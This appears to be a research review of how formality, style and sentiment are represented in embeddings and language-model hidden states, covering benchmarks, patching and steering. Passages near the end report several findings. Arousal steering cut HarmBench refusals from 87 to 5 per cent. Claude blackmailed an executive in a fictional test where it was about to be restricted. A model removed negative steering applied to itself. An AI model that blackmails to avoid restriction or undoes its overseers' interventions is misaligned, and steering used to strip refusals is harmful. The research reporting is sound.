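Niu and Carpuat, in *Discovering Stylistic Variations in Distributional Vector Space Models via Lexical Paraphrases*, used the differences between the embeddings of many paraphrases instead of a short list of seeds. They hypothesized that these differences mostly reflect style, because paraphrases have nearly the same meaning. The directions they found helped to predict how formal a word is. Fitting an axis to human ratings has been less useful for formality, as it did not improve on plain seed axes in Erk and Apidianaki's tests.

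### Sentences with the same content

People write more formally in job applications than to friends, and they also write about different things. A model could therefore do well on many tests of style by rating every text about jobs as formal, without detecting style. Wegmann and Nguyen (2021), in *Does It Capture STEL?*, designed a test that blocks this shortcut. Each item has two pairs of paraphrases, and each pair has one formal and one informal version.

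| | Informal | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | r u a fan of them or something? | Are you one of their fans? |
| Sentences | Oh yea and that young dr got a bad haircut. | Oh, and also, that young physician got an unflattering haircut. |

The model receives the anchors in one order and has to put the sentences in the matching order. It doesn't need to know the word "formal", only to compute how similar two texts are. Let A₁ and A₂ be the vectors of the anchors and S₁ and S₂ those of the sentences. One simple rule is to keep the order S₁, S₂ if the matching similarities add up to more than the crossed ones:

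A₁ · S₁ + A₂ · S₂ > A₁ · S₂ + A₂ · S₁

Moving everything to the left and factoring gives

(A₁ − A₂) · (S₁ − S₂) > 0

Under this rule, an item tests whether the difference between the anchors points to the same side as the difference between the sentences. Subtracting one sentence from the other cancels the content the paraphrases share.

The full test has 815 such items for formality and 815 for complexity, plus 100 each for contractions ("it's" or "it is") and for digits in place of letters ("4ever"). Wegmann and Nguyen generated 918 formality items and 1,195 complexity items, then used crowd workers' answers to remove the ambiguous ones, about a tenth of the formality items and a third of the complexity items. This suggests that people agree more about formality than about complexity. Wegmann and Nguyen also tried a version with only one anchor, in which the model picks the sentence closer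 to it in style, but the expected answer in this version can be wrong. If the anchor is the informal member of its pair but only mildly casual, and the two sentences are very casual and mildly casual, the expected answer is the very casual sentence, although the mildly casual one is closer to the anchor.

Of the 18 methods compared, those based on BERT did better than simple counts of punctuation, three-character sequences or words from psychological categories. This shows that transformers capture more than these few surface features, but it doesn't rule out that they rely on others, such as word length. A rule that compared word lengths would solve the sample item, where the average word has 3.3 letters in the formal anchor and 2.9 in the informal one, and 5.1 letters in the formal sentence and 3.3 in the informal one.

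### Style in embeddings trained to match topics

Search engines and similar programs use text embeddings trained to place passages with related content close together. In *STEB*, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) compared these general-purpose embeddings with embeddings trained on style. Their benchmark contains 96 datasets in seven languages, and they ran 40 models on it, mostly in English. The tasks include grouping texts by author, register or another stylistic label, deciding whether two texts share such a label, finding an author's other writings in a large collection, and ordering texts by style as in STEL. In a further probing task, a linear classifier predicts countable features of the language from a text's embedding.

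A stricter version of the ordering task adds a distractor, a text that shares the topic of the anchors but not their style. In a toy example, the first coordinate holds content about fans, the second holds content about haircuts, and the third holds style. The informal and formal anchors, both about fans, are (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). The informal and formal sentences about a haircut are (0, 10, 1) and (0, 10, −1). The rule above orders these correctly because the content cancels. A search for the text most similar to the informal anchor fails, however. The anchor's dot product with the informal sentence about the haircut is 1, while its dot product with the formal sentence about fans is 99. The third coordinate separates formal from informal perfectly, but content has ten times the weight of style.

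The table gives a selection of the English results, with scores out of 100.

| Model | What it was trained on | Ordering with a distractor | Probing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance | style, with content held fixed | 44.0 | 57.9 | 49.3 |
| CISR | authorship, across different topics | 33.8 | 52.5 | 45.6 |
| LUAR-CRUD | authorship | 19.8 | 53.8 | 50.8 |
| E5-large-v2 | related meaning | 15.8 | 49.0 | 41.8 |
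| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | related meaning | 23.1 | 43.0 | 34.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | filling in hidden words | 20.7 | 57.9 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | predicting the next token | 24.9 | 43.0 | 36.6 |

Seven of the nine style-trained embeddings had a higher overall score than E5-large-v2, the best general-purpose embedding. The gap comes from several tasks, however, and training on style isn't enough to overcome the distractors. LUAR-CRUD was trained to recognize authors, who tend to return to the same subjects, and it did worse with distractors than the general-purpose Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The models that did best had been trained on examples that separate style from content. Even StyleDistance got fewer than half the answers right, and some of its advantage comes from training that included two of the eleven datasets. Without those two, its lead over CISR in this kind of task shrinks to about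 2 points.

Further evidence comes from testing whether models can tell if two texts have the same author. On easy pairs, where topic helps, the general-purpose Jina Embeddings v3 scored 88.8 and CISR scored 79.4. On hard pairs, where topic doesn't help, Jina fell to 44.8, below the 50 expected from guessing, while CISR scored 65.6.

General-purpose embeddings still retain much information about style. The probing task divides each feature into five equally common classes, so guessing would be right about 20 per cent of the time, but a classifier using E5-large-v2 embeddings reached 49 per cent. Training a model to match meanings rewards it for giving paraphrases nearly the same vector. This probably shrinks differences of style to directions with little weight, which barely affect a cosine over the whole vector but which a classifier can still use. RoBERTa, which had no such training, scored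 higher than every general-purpose embedding both in probing and overall, which is consistent with this explanation. An axis also measures only one direction at a time, so a formality axis could work in an embedding that does badly on STEB. Rivera Soto and colleagues did not test this, and the probing task uses features that a program can count, which are at best components of formality.

### Informal register in hidden states

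Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, looked for informality inside Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. They collected 8,621 uses of English, Hebrew and Russian words that have both a slang and a literal sense. "Sick", for example, occurs in sentences about illness and in praise of a car. Because the word is the same in both, its spelling, length and overall frequency can't distinguish slang from literal uses. GPT-4o-mini labelled each use as slang or literal, with a precision of at least 0.92.

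They then used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a few active units out of a large dictionary, here 131,072. Each unit, called a latent, has its own direction in the model's space and an activation that is zero or positive. For each latent i, Kialy and colleagues measured how much more often it is active on slang:

Δᵢ = P(i active | slang) − P(i active | literal)

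The researchers ranked the latents by Δ in each language and compared the top 100. At layer 20, ten latents appeared in all three lists. When the researchers shuffled the labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 latents and the largest was 7. Still, 210 latents appeared in only one language's list, so most of the model's representation of slang seems to be specific to a language.

The ten shared latents point in loosely related directions, not a single one. Their average cosine with each other is 0.15 (an angle of about 81 degrees), far above the average cosine for random latents, which is nearly 0.

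To test whether the model uses them, Kialy and colleagues averaged the ten directions, scaled the result v to length one and added it to the hidden state at every generated token:

h′ = h + αv

The researchers had the model complete 20 sentence openings in nine languages, using six values of α from −150 (meant to make the text formal) to 100 (meant to make it informal). GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. Formality fell as α rose in every language, with correlations between −0.33 and −0.51. The researchers had not used six of the languages, including Japanese and Amharic, to choose the latents. Random latents did not have this effect. The ratings are only moderately reliable, because they correlated at 0.62 with human ratings in the four languages checked, each of which had one human rater.

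Steering changed formality mostly in the informal direction. In the six unseen languages, average formality was 0.55 at the strongest formal setting and 0.25 at the strongest informal one. After the opening "Yo, that party was…", formal steering produced "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people", which is plain English but not particularly formal. This may be because Kialy and colleagues built the direction by contrasting slang with literal uses. A literal use of "fire" is neutral, so nothing in the data represents the formal pole. In addition, a latent's activation cannot go below zero. Once steering in the opposite direction has cancelled a latent's contribution, stronger steering moves the hidden state to a region that ordinary text may never produce. The result supports a causal direction for informality but does not show whether formality is its opposite or something separate.

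A direction with two explicit poles would test that better. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) builds directions from the average hidden states of texts in a target style and texts in contrasting styles. Formal and informal texts would suit this method, but the study applied it to emotions such as joy and anger.

### Separating formality from frequency, length and topic

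Like Erk and Apidianaki, Lyu and colleagues compared their axes with a ranking by word frequency. Beating that baseline isn't quite enough, though, because an axis could combine frequency with some other confound. A partial correlation asks how well the axis x agrees with the ratings y among words of similar frequency z:

r = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Suppose an axis has a correlation of 0.5 with formality ratings and −0.7 with word frequency, and the ratings have a correlation of −0.4 with frequency. The partial correlation between the axis and the ratings, controlling for frequency, is then 0.34, about a third lower than 0.5. The same formula can control for word length.

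Some word pairs can help test whether an axis measures formality rather than word length or rarity. Pavlick and Nenkova's scores rank "yes" as more formal than "yeah", and "now" as more formal than "nowadays". In both pairs the more formal word is shorter, and "now" is much more common than "nowadays". An axis that ranked longer words as more formal would get both pairs wrong, and one that ranked rarer words as more formal would get the second pair wrong.

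Kialy and colleagues control most strictly for frequency and length, because they compare slang and literal uses of the same word. But a word's slang sense can be rarer than its literal sense, and it often expresses enthusiasm. They acknowledge that the two uses may differ in meaning, topic and emotion as well as in register. STEL, by contrast, holds content fixed but lets the length and rarity of the words vary. STEB's distractors and hard pairs also control for topic, but its texts keep their natural lengths. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) also keeps the topic constant, and relates differences in stylistic features to how widely the embeddings scatter.

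A single test could combine all three controls, for instance by using paraphrases matched for word length and frequency. But this would risk removing part of the formality the test is meant to measure, because people are formal partly by choosing long, rare words where short ones would do. An axis with no trace of length or frequency might therefore fit the human ratings worse without being a purer measure of formality.

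## Sentiment inside transformer models

Steering like that of Kialy and colleagues shows what happens when a researcher pushes hidden states along a direction, but not what the model loses without that direction. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of both pushing along and removing a direction for sentiment (how positive or negative a text is). They used GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models from 2019, and Pythia, a family of research models from 2023. These models are old and small by current standards, and the largest had 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

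### Finding the direction

Tigges and colleagues filled in the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is" with an adjective and a verb that were either both positive, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both negative, such as "horrible" and "hated". They used the hidden states at 55 adjectives to find a direction at each layer, and kept 30 adjectives for testing.

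They compared five methods for finding a sentiment direction. Three of them also appear in work on static embeddings: the difference between the average positive and average negative vectors, the first principal component, and the weights of a logistic regression. K-means sorts the vectors into two clusters without using the labels, and the direction runs from one cluster's centre to the other's. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also uses the model's output. It swaps the component along a trial direction between positive and negative prompts, and adjusts the direction to maximise the swap's effect on the prediction.

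In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the pairwise cosine similarities of the five directions ranged from 0.73 (DAS and K-means) to 0.99 (the difference of averages and logistic regression). Their cosine similarities with a random direction were at most 0.02. Tigges and colleagues concluded that all five approximate the same direction. Some agreement was to be expected because the methods used the same adjectives and would share any quirk of that list.

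They also projected tokens from a large collection of web pages onto the K-means direction and had GPT-4 label each token in context as positive, neutral or negative. Most tokens at one end were negative, most at the other end were positive, and most in the broad middle were neutral. For the most extreme 0.1 per cent of tokens at each end, classifications based on the five directions matched GPT-4's labels in 78 to 89 per cent of cases. This supports the claim about order at the ends of the axis but is weak evidence about the order of mildly positive and mildly negative words.

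### Patching and ablation

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects a model's output by copying it from one run to another. The researcher writes two prompts of the same length, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", then runs the model on the "great" prompt and saves its hidden states. While the model runs on the "terrible" prompt, the researcher replaces the hidden state at one chosen token and layer with the saved one and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the model now predicts a positive continuation, later layers must be using something in the copied state.

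Directional patching moves only the component along one direction. If h is the hidden state in the "terrible" run, g the one in the "great" run and d the sentiment direction, scaled to length one, the new state is

h′ = h − (h · d)d + (g · d)d

Directional ablation removes the component along d and puts nothing in its place:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

Suppose a toy hidden state holds sentiment in its third coordinate and is (2, 5, −3) in the "terrible" run and (4, 1, 3) in the "great" run. The interventions change the "terrible" run as follows.

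| Intervention | Resulting hidden state |
|---|---|
| None | (2, 5, −3) |
| Patching the whole state | (4, 1, 3) |
| Directional patching | (2, 5, 3) |
| Directional ablation | (2, 5, 0) |
| Steering by +10 | (2, 5, 7) |

Tigges and colleagues measured the effect of patching with the logit difference, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of positive and negative continuations such as "great" and "terrible". On their scale, a shift of 0 per cent means that patching had no effect, and 100 per cent means that it changed the output as much as changing the prompt would. They also counted how often patching changed which continuation was more probable.

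The table gives the results for Pythia 1.4b at the best layer for each method. The template prompts contained adjectives that the researchers had not used to find the direction. The researchers also made 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews with human ratings.

| Method | Template: shift | Template: flipped | SST: shift | SST: flipped |
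|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Difference of averages | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

A direction learned from a few dozen adjectives in one template also affects the model's response to real reviews. The five directions are similar when measured by cosine, but on SST the DAS direction flipped about three times as many answers as any other. Part of the gap arises because an answer flips only when the shift passes roughly the halfway point, so a method that averages a 47 per cent shift flips many more answers than one that averages 28 per cent.

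Tigges and colleagues also ran DAS with two and three dimensions instead of one. The shift on SST fell from 47.0 per cent with one dimension to 42.8 with two and 35.9 with three, so the extra dimensions probably captured peculiarities of the template. Directions from intermediate layers transferred best to SST. This suggests that the direction is more than a property of individual words in the input table, because otherwise directions from the first layers should have transferred best.

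For the ablation, the researchers had Pythia 2.8b label SST reviews as positive or negative, and kept the correctly labelled reviews that contained at least one comma. Accuracy therefore started at 100 per cent, while guessing would give 50. When they removed the DAS direction from every token at every layer, accuracy fell to 62 per cent, a loss of 76 per cent of the model's above-chance accuracy. The logit difference fell by 71 per cent. Removing random directions changed both measures by less than 1 per cent, so merely disturbing the hidden states doesn't explain the loss. The remaining above-chance accuracy must have come from information outside the DAS direction.

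### How sentiment gathers at commas and names

GPT-2 small stores sentiment on neutral words as well as on the words that express it. Tigges and colleagues traced the template task to nine attention heads, which copy information between tokens. Some heads copied sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the second "movie" in the prompt. At the end of the prompt, other heads read sentiment from both that token and the original words. Tigges and colleagues call this gathering of sentiment at neutral tokens "summarization".

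In one sentiment task, Pythia 2.8b read prompts in which John hates parties and avoids them, Mary loves parties and joins them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The prompts end with "John feels very", and the model has to choose between "excited" and "nervous". Several attention heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and copied information from it to the second "John" and to "feels". Later heads used the information at those two tokens to make the prediction.

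The researchers compared the commas with the phrases before them by patching each separately and both together. They held the attention pattern fixed so that the model could not attend to other tokens instead. Patching both reduced the logit difference by 75 per cent. Patching only the phrases reduced it by 38 per cent and patching only the commas reduced it by 37 per cent, so the commas mattered about as much as the phrases.

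They also inserted irrelevant sentences, such as one about John's red hat, after each preference and compared the effect of patching the full stop with that of patching the phrase. With no extra text, patching the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrase. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22.

On the SST reviews, removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36 per cent of the accuracy above chance. Removing it everywhere eliminated 76 per cent of the accuracy above chance, so commas account for nearly half of the effect. Measured by logit difference, they account for about a quarter (18 per cent out of 71). Replacing each comma's whole vector with the average comma vector lowered accuracy by 19 points, only one more than removing the sentiment direction alone. Almost everything commas contribute to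 this task therefore seems to lie along that direction.

A token's projection in a transformer can reflect the sentiment of earlier text rather than that of the token itself. A comma, for example, can have a strongly negative projection because of the clause before it.

### What happens to "good" in "not good"

In the first layer, the hidden state for "good" should have a positive projection even after "not", because it still mostly reflects the word itself. Attention can then bring in the earlier "not", so the projection should fall in later layers. A film that is not good may be average, so the projection of "good" might fall only to neutral or slightly below. "You never fail" is high praise, so the projection of "fail" should become clearly positive. If the negation comes after the word, as in "Good? Hardly", the state at "good" can't change in a model that reads from left to right, and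 any reversal has to appear at a later token.

Tigges and colleagues tested 27 examples of negation in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the projections of "fail" and "doubt" onto the sentiment direction changed from negative to positive after a few layers. Between layers 1 and 10, the projection of the negated word changed sign in 78 to 100 per cent of the examples, depending on the method used to find the direction. The median size of the reversal also varied by method, from 44 per cent for the first principal component to 107 per cent for DAS. These percentages appear to be relative to the word's original distance from the average.

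The researchers also found individual neurons that respond to negation. One was active on "hesitate" in "I would not hesitate" but not in "I would always hesitate". An attention head in an earlier layer attended from "hesitate" to "not", but not to "always". The researchers describe these examples as anecdotal and did not work out the full mechanism.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, got a different result in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model from Anthropic. They compared users who said they felt an emotion with users who said they didn't. In early layers, the vector for the emotion was similarly active on the emotion word in both cases. By the late layers, it was still strongly active for users who said they felt the emotion, but for the others it had dropped to near zero without moving to the opposite side.

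The two results may differ because the negated sentences mean different things. The examples that Tigges and colleagues print mostly negate something bad in a way that implies something good, whereas a person who isn't happy need not be sad. The directions also differ, since Tigges and colleagues' runs from negative to positive, while Sofroniew and colleagues contrast one emotion with the average of many. Negating a factual statement is a separate problem, because it changes whether the statement is true and not just its tone.

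### The word, the passage and the reply

Sofroniew and colleagues' vectors also help separate kinds of sentiment that a single projection can confuse. To build them, the researchers had the model write stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, such as "calm" or "desperate". They averaged the hidden states for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text.

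In one test, a user says that a marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, and then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The early layers reflected the word itself, differing between the two versions mainly at "hard" and "good". The late layers continued to differ during the party description, so they reflected the passage.

The sentiment of the model's reply can differ from both. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts in which a suitable answer has a different tone from the user's message, for instance when a user cheerfully dismisses chest pains. They measured the emotion vectors at the end of the message and at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The values at these two positions correlated at only 0.11. The values in the reply correlated at 0.87 with those at the colon and at 0.59 with those at the end of the message.

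Even on the user's own words, an emotion vector's activation may not match the user's mood. When a user reported feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol, the "terrified" vector was more active in the late layers if the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000. The user was equally cheerful in both versions, so the difference reflects the danger of the larger dose.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that, in conversations, the vectors for the current speaker's emotions were nearly at right angles to those for the other participant's. The pattern held when they replaced the human and the assistant with two generic characters. An axis built from one speaker's sentiment could therefore miss the other's almost entirely.

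They also looked for a signal that would follow a speaker's mood from token to token, even when the mood was irrelevant to the text. A classifier they trained did well on their test dialogues, but the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most strongly had little emotional content. They concluded that the model may not keep such a signal in a linear form, and may instead retrieve a character's emotion from earlier tokens when needed.

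### Valence and arousal in newer models

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to excited. Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis to their 171 emotion vectors. The first component accounted for 26 per cent of the variance among the vectors and the second for 15 per cent, leaving more than half in other dimensions. These percentages do not apply to hidden states in general. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in an earlier human study, the first component correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, and the second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this pattern surprising, since they would expect a simple embedding of the emotion words to show something similar.

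In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) fitted valence and arousal axes in Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. They started with 211,225 texts labelled with emotions, kept those with a single label, and averaged the hidden states for each of 27 emotions. They subtracted the average for neutral texts from each emotion's average. They then looked for the combinations of principal components that best matched the model's own ratings of the 27 emotion names.

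In Llama, the fitted axes correlated at 0.97 with these ratings for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The first principal component alone reached 0.89 for valence, while no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. With only 27 points and several components to combine, a close fit is easy to get, so a better test is how the axes order other words. Across 44,728 English words with human ratings, the correlation at the best layer was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on a situation, which an isolated word doesn't provide.

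They then steered Llama along the axes while it answered neutral questions and continued neutral stories. A separate model rated the text on scales from 1 to 5.

| Direction of steering | Change in rated valence | Change in rated arousal |
|---|---|---|
| More pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Less pleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| More aroused | negligible | +0.50 |
| Less aroused | negligible | −0.16 |

Steering towards pleasantness raised arousal about as much as steering towards arousal did, an example of spillover. Steering towards unpleasantness also raised arousal, perhaps because people tend to rate both very pleasant and very unpleasant words as arousing.

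Steering along arousal also changed how often the model refused requests. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, strong steering towards arousal cut refusals from 87 to 5 per cent. Steering the other way raised refusals on another benchmark, XSTest, from 8 to 86 per cent. Random directions had no systematic effect. Sun and colleagues suggest that words typical of refusals, such as "can't" and "sorry", lie in a different part of the plane from words like "sure", so steering changes their probabilities directly. If so, steering could affect refusals without any general state of calm or excitement inside the model.

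Emotion vectors also affect the choices a model reports. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between all pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector to the tokens that describe an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's ordinary activity had predicted the model's preferences.

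Steering can change the words a model writes, and the model may then be responding to those words rather than to the steering itself. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed an experiment to avoid this problem. They built a valence direction from passages about four pleasant states, such as contentment, and four unpleasant ones, such as dread. The model first wrote, without steering, about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Berg and Kaiser then ran the same text through the model again, adding the valence direction only while it processed the turns about one zone. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

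The model became more likely to choose the steered zone as the steering became more positive, and this effect was robust in five of seven open-weight models. Because the text was identical in every condition, the information must have come from the vectors that a transformer stores for earlier tokens, much as Pythia used what it had stored at commas. In the OLMo-2-32B family, the effect was nearly absent before training on human-facing tasks and emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers. Whether a model uses valence to choose may therefore depend on how its developers trained it. Neither Berg and Kaiser nor Sofroniew and colleagues conclude from their results that a model has feelings.

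### How reliably steering works

Steering can have the opposite effect on many prompts even when its average effect is the intended one. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each prompt separately, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and attitudes. Their vector was the average difference between the hidden states at the answer that shows the trait and at the answer that doesn't. They added it at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how much the model favoured the answer with the trait. A prompt's steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to the seven results, and a negative slope means that steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

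Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets it was negative for almost half of the prompts. The form of the answers was part of the reason. On some datasets, for example, the model was much easier to steer when the answer showing the trait was "Yes" than when it was "No". A vector that mostly makes the model more likely to answer "Yes" increases the trait where "Yes" shows it and decreases the trait where "No" does, so it has the wrong effect on half the prompts in a balanced dataset. Tan and colleagues found this bias even though they had balanced the answers when they built their vectors.

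Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven types of prompt for building the vectors. All seven worked on average, but the effect varied greatly between examples and was often the reverse of the one intended. Steering worked better when the differences between positive and negative training examples were more nearly parallel, the property PairDir measures for seed words. It also worked better when the positive and negative hidden states were further apart. These studies mostly concern behaviours more complicated than sentiment, so their failure rates may not apply to a good–bad axis.

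#### Differences between the poles

Steerability is a single slope fitted across both steering directions, so it can't show whether a vector works equally well in each. If positive steering raises the logit difference by 2 per unit and negative steering does nothing, the line fitted through Tan and colleagues' seven strengths has a slope of 1. This is the same slope as for a vector that changes the logit difference by 1 per unit in both directions.

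Sun and colleagues' results show why the effect of steering needs to be measured separately in each direction. Steering changed valence almost equally in both directions (+0.75 and −0.73), but it raised arousal by 0.50 and lowered it by only 0.16. Average arousal without steering was 3.29, further from the bottom of the scale than from the top, so a lack of room on the scale doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the answers to neutral questions were already about as calm as ordinary prose gets.

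Equal changes in rating wouldn't guarantee equally usable text either. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know the steering direction agreed that steering along a joy–anger axis changed the emotion as intended. But the text stayed fluent when steered towards joy and became incoherent and full of garbled profanity when steered towards anger. Steering to anger through a neutral point produced better-formed words, but the raters still found the text incoherent.

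Berg and Kaiser found a different asymmetry when they gave OLMo-2-32B tools to change its own steering. The model used a tool to turn on positive steering no more often than it did when there was no steering to turn on. But it regularly removed negative steering, more often as the dose increased, and significantly more often than it removed steering in random directions.

Very strong steering can also change a behaviour in ways the measure does not capture. Sofroniew and colleagues tested Claude in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive who was about to restrict it. Subtracting the "calm" vector increased blackmail, but at the strongest setting the model often revealed the executive's affair to the whole company instead. Counting only blackmail attempts would make this look like an improvement.

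### Why removing a direction is stronger evidence

Steering shows that a direction can change the output, while ablation tests whether the output depends on what the direction ordinarily carries. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for all ordinary text, but later layers multiply it by large weights. Adding 10 to it would change the output dramatically, even though the model never uses the coordinate on ordinary text and removing it would have no effect.

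In some cases steering has to work. If a researcher adds α(u_good − u_bad) to the final hidden state, where u_good and u_bad are the output vectors for "good" and "bad", the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities rises by

α‖u_good − u_bad‖²

This is positive for any positive α, whatever the earlier layers do with sentiment. Successfully steering the model near the end of the network is therefore poor evidence that it used a good–bad axis to process the text.

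Ablation can also mislead. If a model stores the same information in two places, removing one may have little effect even though the model normally uses it. If a direction also carries information unrelated to sentiment, removing it may hurt performance because that other information is lost. When a component's usual values are far from zero, setting it to zero can be an unusual intervention, so researchers sometimes set it to its average value instead.

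Another weakness of Tigges and colleagues' ablation is that the 76 per cent figure comes only from the DAS direction. DAS selects a direction for its effect on the output, and the researchers warn that it can overfit or produce hidden states that ordinary text wouldn't. The simpler methods found similar directions, but these had much weaker effects on real reviews. Still, the researchers tested the ablation on reviews that had not been used to fit the DAS direction, and removing random directions did almost nothing.

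The experiments on newer models described here all add or subtract a fixed amount along a direction. Sofroniew and colleagues came closest to ablation when they subtracted the "desperate" vector, which reduced blackmail. But they subtracted the same amount whether the hidden state contained much of that component or none. The evidence that a model ordinarily relies on a sentiment axis is therefore more direct for Pythia than for the later, much larger models.

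## Describing words on many correlated axes

Respondents in Osgood and colleagues' studies rated each concept on 50 scales, and researchers have since placed words on hundreds of embedding axes at once. The axes are correlated because kind things also tend to be good and strong things tend to be large. A word's position on one axis therefore helps predict its position on others, and researchers can describe a word on all the axes together in more than one way.

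### Hundreds of separate projections

The simplest method treats each axis separately. *SemAxis* (An, Kwak and Ahn, 2018) does this with 732 axes. An and colleagues took antonym pairs from ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts, and dropped redundant pairs, such as empower–forbid alongside empower–prohibit. Crowd workers then removed pairs that weren't really opposites, such as "have" and "has". A word's score on an axis is the cosine between its vector and the difference between the vectors of the two poles. To make the poles more robust, An and colleagues averaged each antonym's vector with those of its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. Lucy and colleagues criticised this kind of expansion because it pulls "green", in the sense of inexperienced, towards "red".

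The scores let a researcher rank the axes for a word and compare groups of writers. An and colleagues trained a separate embedding for each of several Reddit forums, all starting from the same general embedding. "Mario" scored as more likable and honorable in a forum for Nintendo players than in one for PlayStation players. "Immigration" scored as more positive among supporters of Donald Trump than among supporters of Bernie Sanders, but this result was misleading. When the researchers read the comments, they found that Trump's supporters often wrote that they "support" or "agree" with banning immigration, so the positive words near "immigration" referred to the ban.

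An and colleagues compared only the sentiment axis with human judgments. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive word scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. With ten seed words per pole, the axis reached 92.2 per cent, slightly above three methods that were more complicated. They then built 100 axes from one positive and one negative word each. The good–bad axis reached 92.4 per cent, the happy–evil axis reached 67.2, and the average was 78.2. Adding ten neighbours to each word raised the average to 80.6.

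They argue that the validation carries over to other axes built the same way. The gap between good–bad and happy–evil is a reason to doubt this, since both were meant to measure the same property. Each of the 732 axes starts from a single pair, and a user cannot tell whether that pair resembles good–bad or happy–evil.

The average absolute cosine between two of the 732 axes was 0.062, compared with 0.046 for random directions in 300 dimensions. An and colleagues took the low average as evidence that the axes cover distinct meanings, but it is also compatible with a good deal of overlap, because axes built from single pairs are noisy and noise lowers the cosine between them. In the text2map tutorial, two pairs meant for the same soft–hard axis had an average cosine of only 0.169. If noise of that size affects every pair, two scales whose true directions have a cosine of 0.5 would appear to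 have one of about 0.08 when each axis comes from a single pair, and about 0.34 when each comes from ten.

### Coordinates instead of projections

Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, wanted to replace the unlabelled entries of a word's vector with positions between named opposites. They looked for a set of coordinates that rebuilds the original vector when each axis is multiplied by its coordinate and the results are added up. Let D be the matrix whose N rows are the differences between antonyms, each with d entries. The coordinates e of a word w then satisfy

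Dᵀe = w

and POLAR computes them as

e = (Dᵀ)⁺w

The symbol ⁺ stands for the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which exists for every matrix, not only for the square matrices that have an ordinary inverse. If no set of coordinates rebuilds w exactly, the pseudo-inverse gives one that comes closest. If more than one set does, it gives the one with the smallest sum of squares.

Suppose a = (1, 0) runs from bad to good and b = (0.5, 0.866) runs from cruel to kind. Both have length one, and their cosine similarity is 0.5.

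| Word | Projection onto a | Projection onto b | Coordinate on a | Coordinate on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.87 | −0.58 | 1.15 |

The first word projects 0.5 onto b because the two axes point partly the same way, but its coordinate on b is 0 because a alone is enough to rebuild the word. The third word has a neutral projection onto good–bad but a negative coordinate on that axis. Rebuilding it takes a large amount of b, which adds some goodness, and the negative coordinate cancels that.

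A projection answers the question a respondent answers, since people mark each scale on its own and would hardly call something good neutral between kind and cruel. A coordinate resembles a coefficient in multiple regression. It measures what one axis contributes once all the others are in use, so it depends on the entire list. If we removed a from the list, the first word's coordinate on b would change from 0 to 0.5. When no axis is a combination of the others, the relationship is

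e = (DDᵀ)⁻¹Dw

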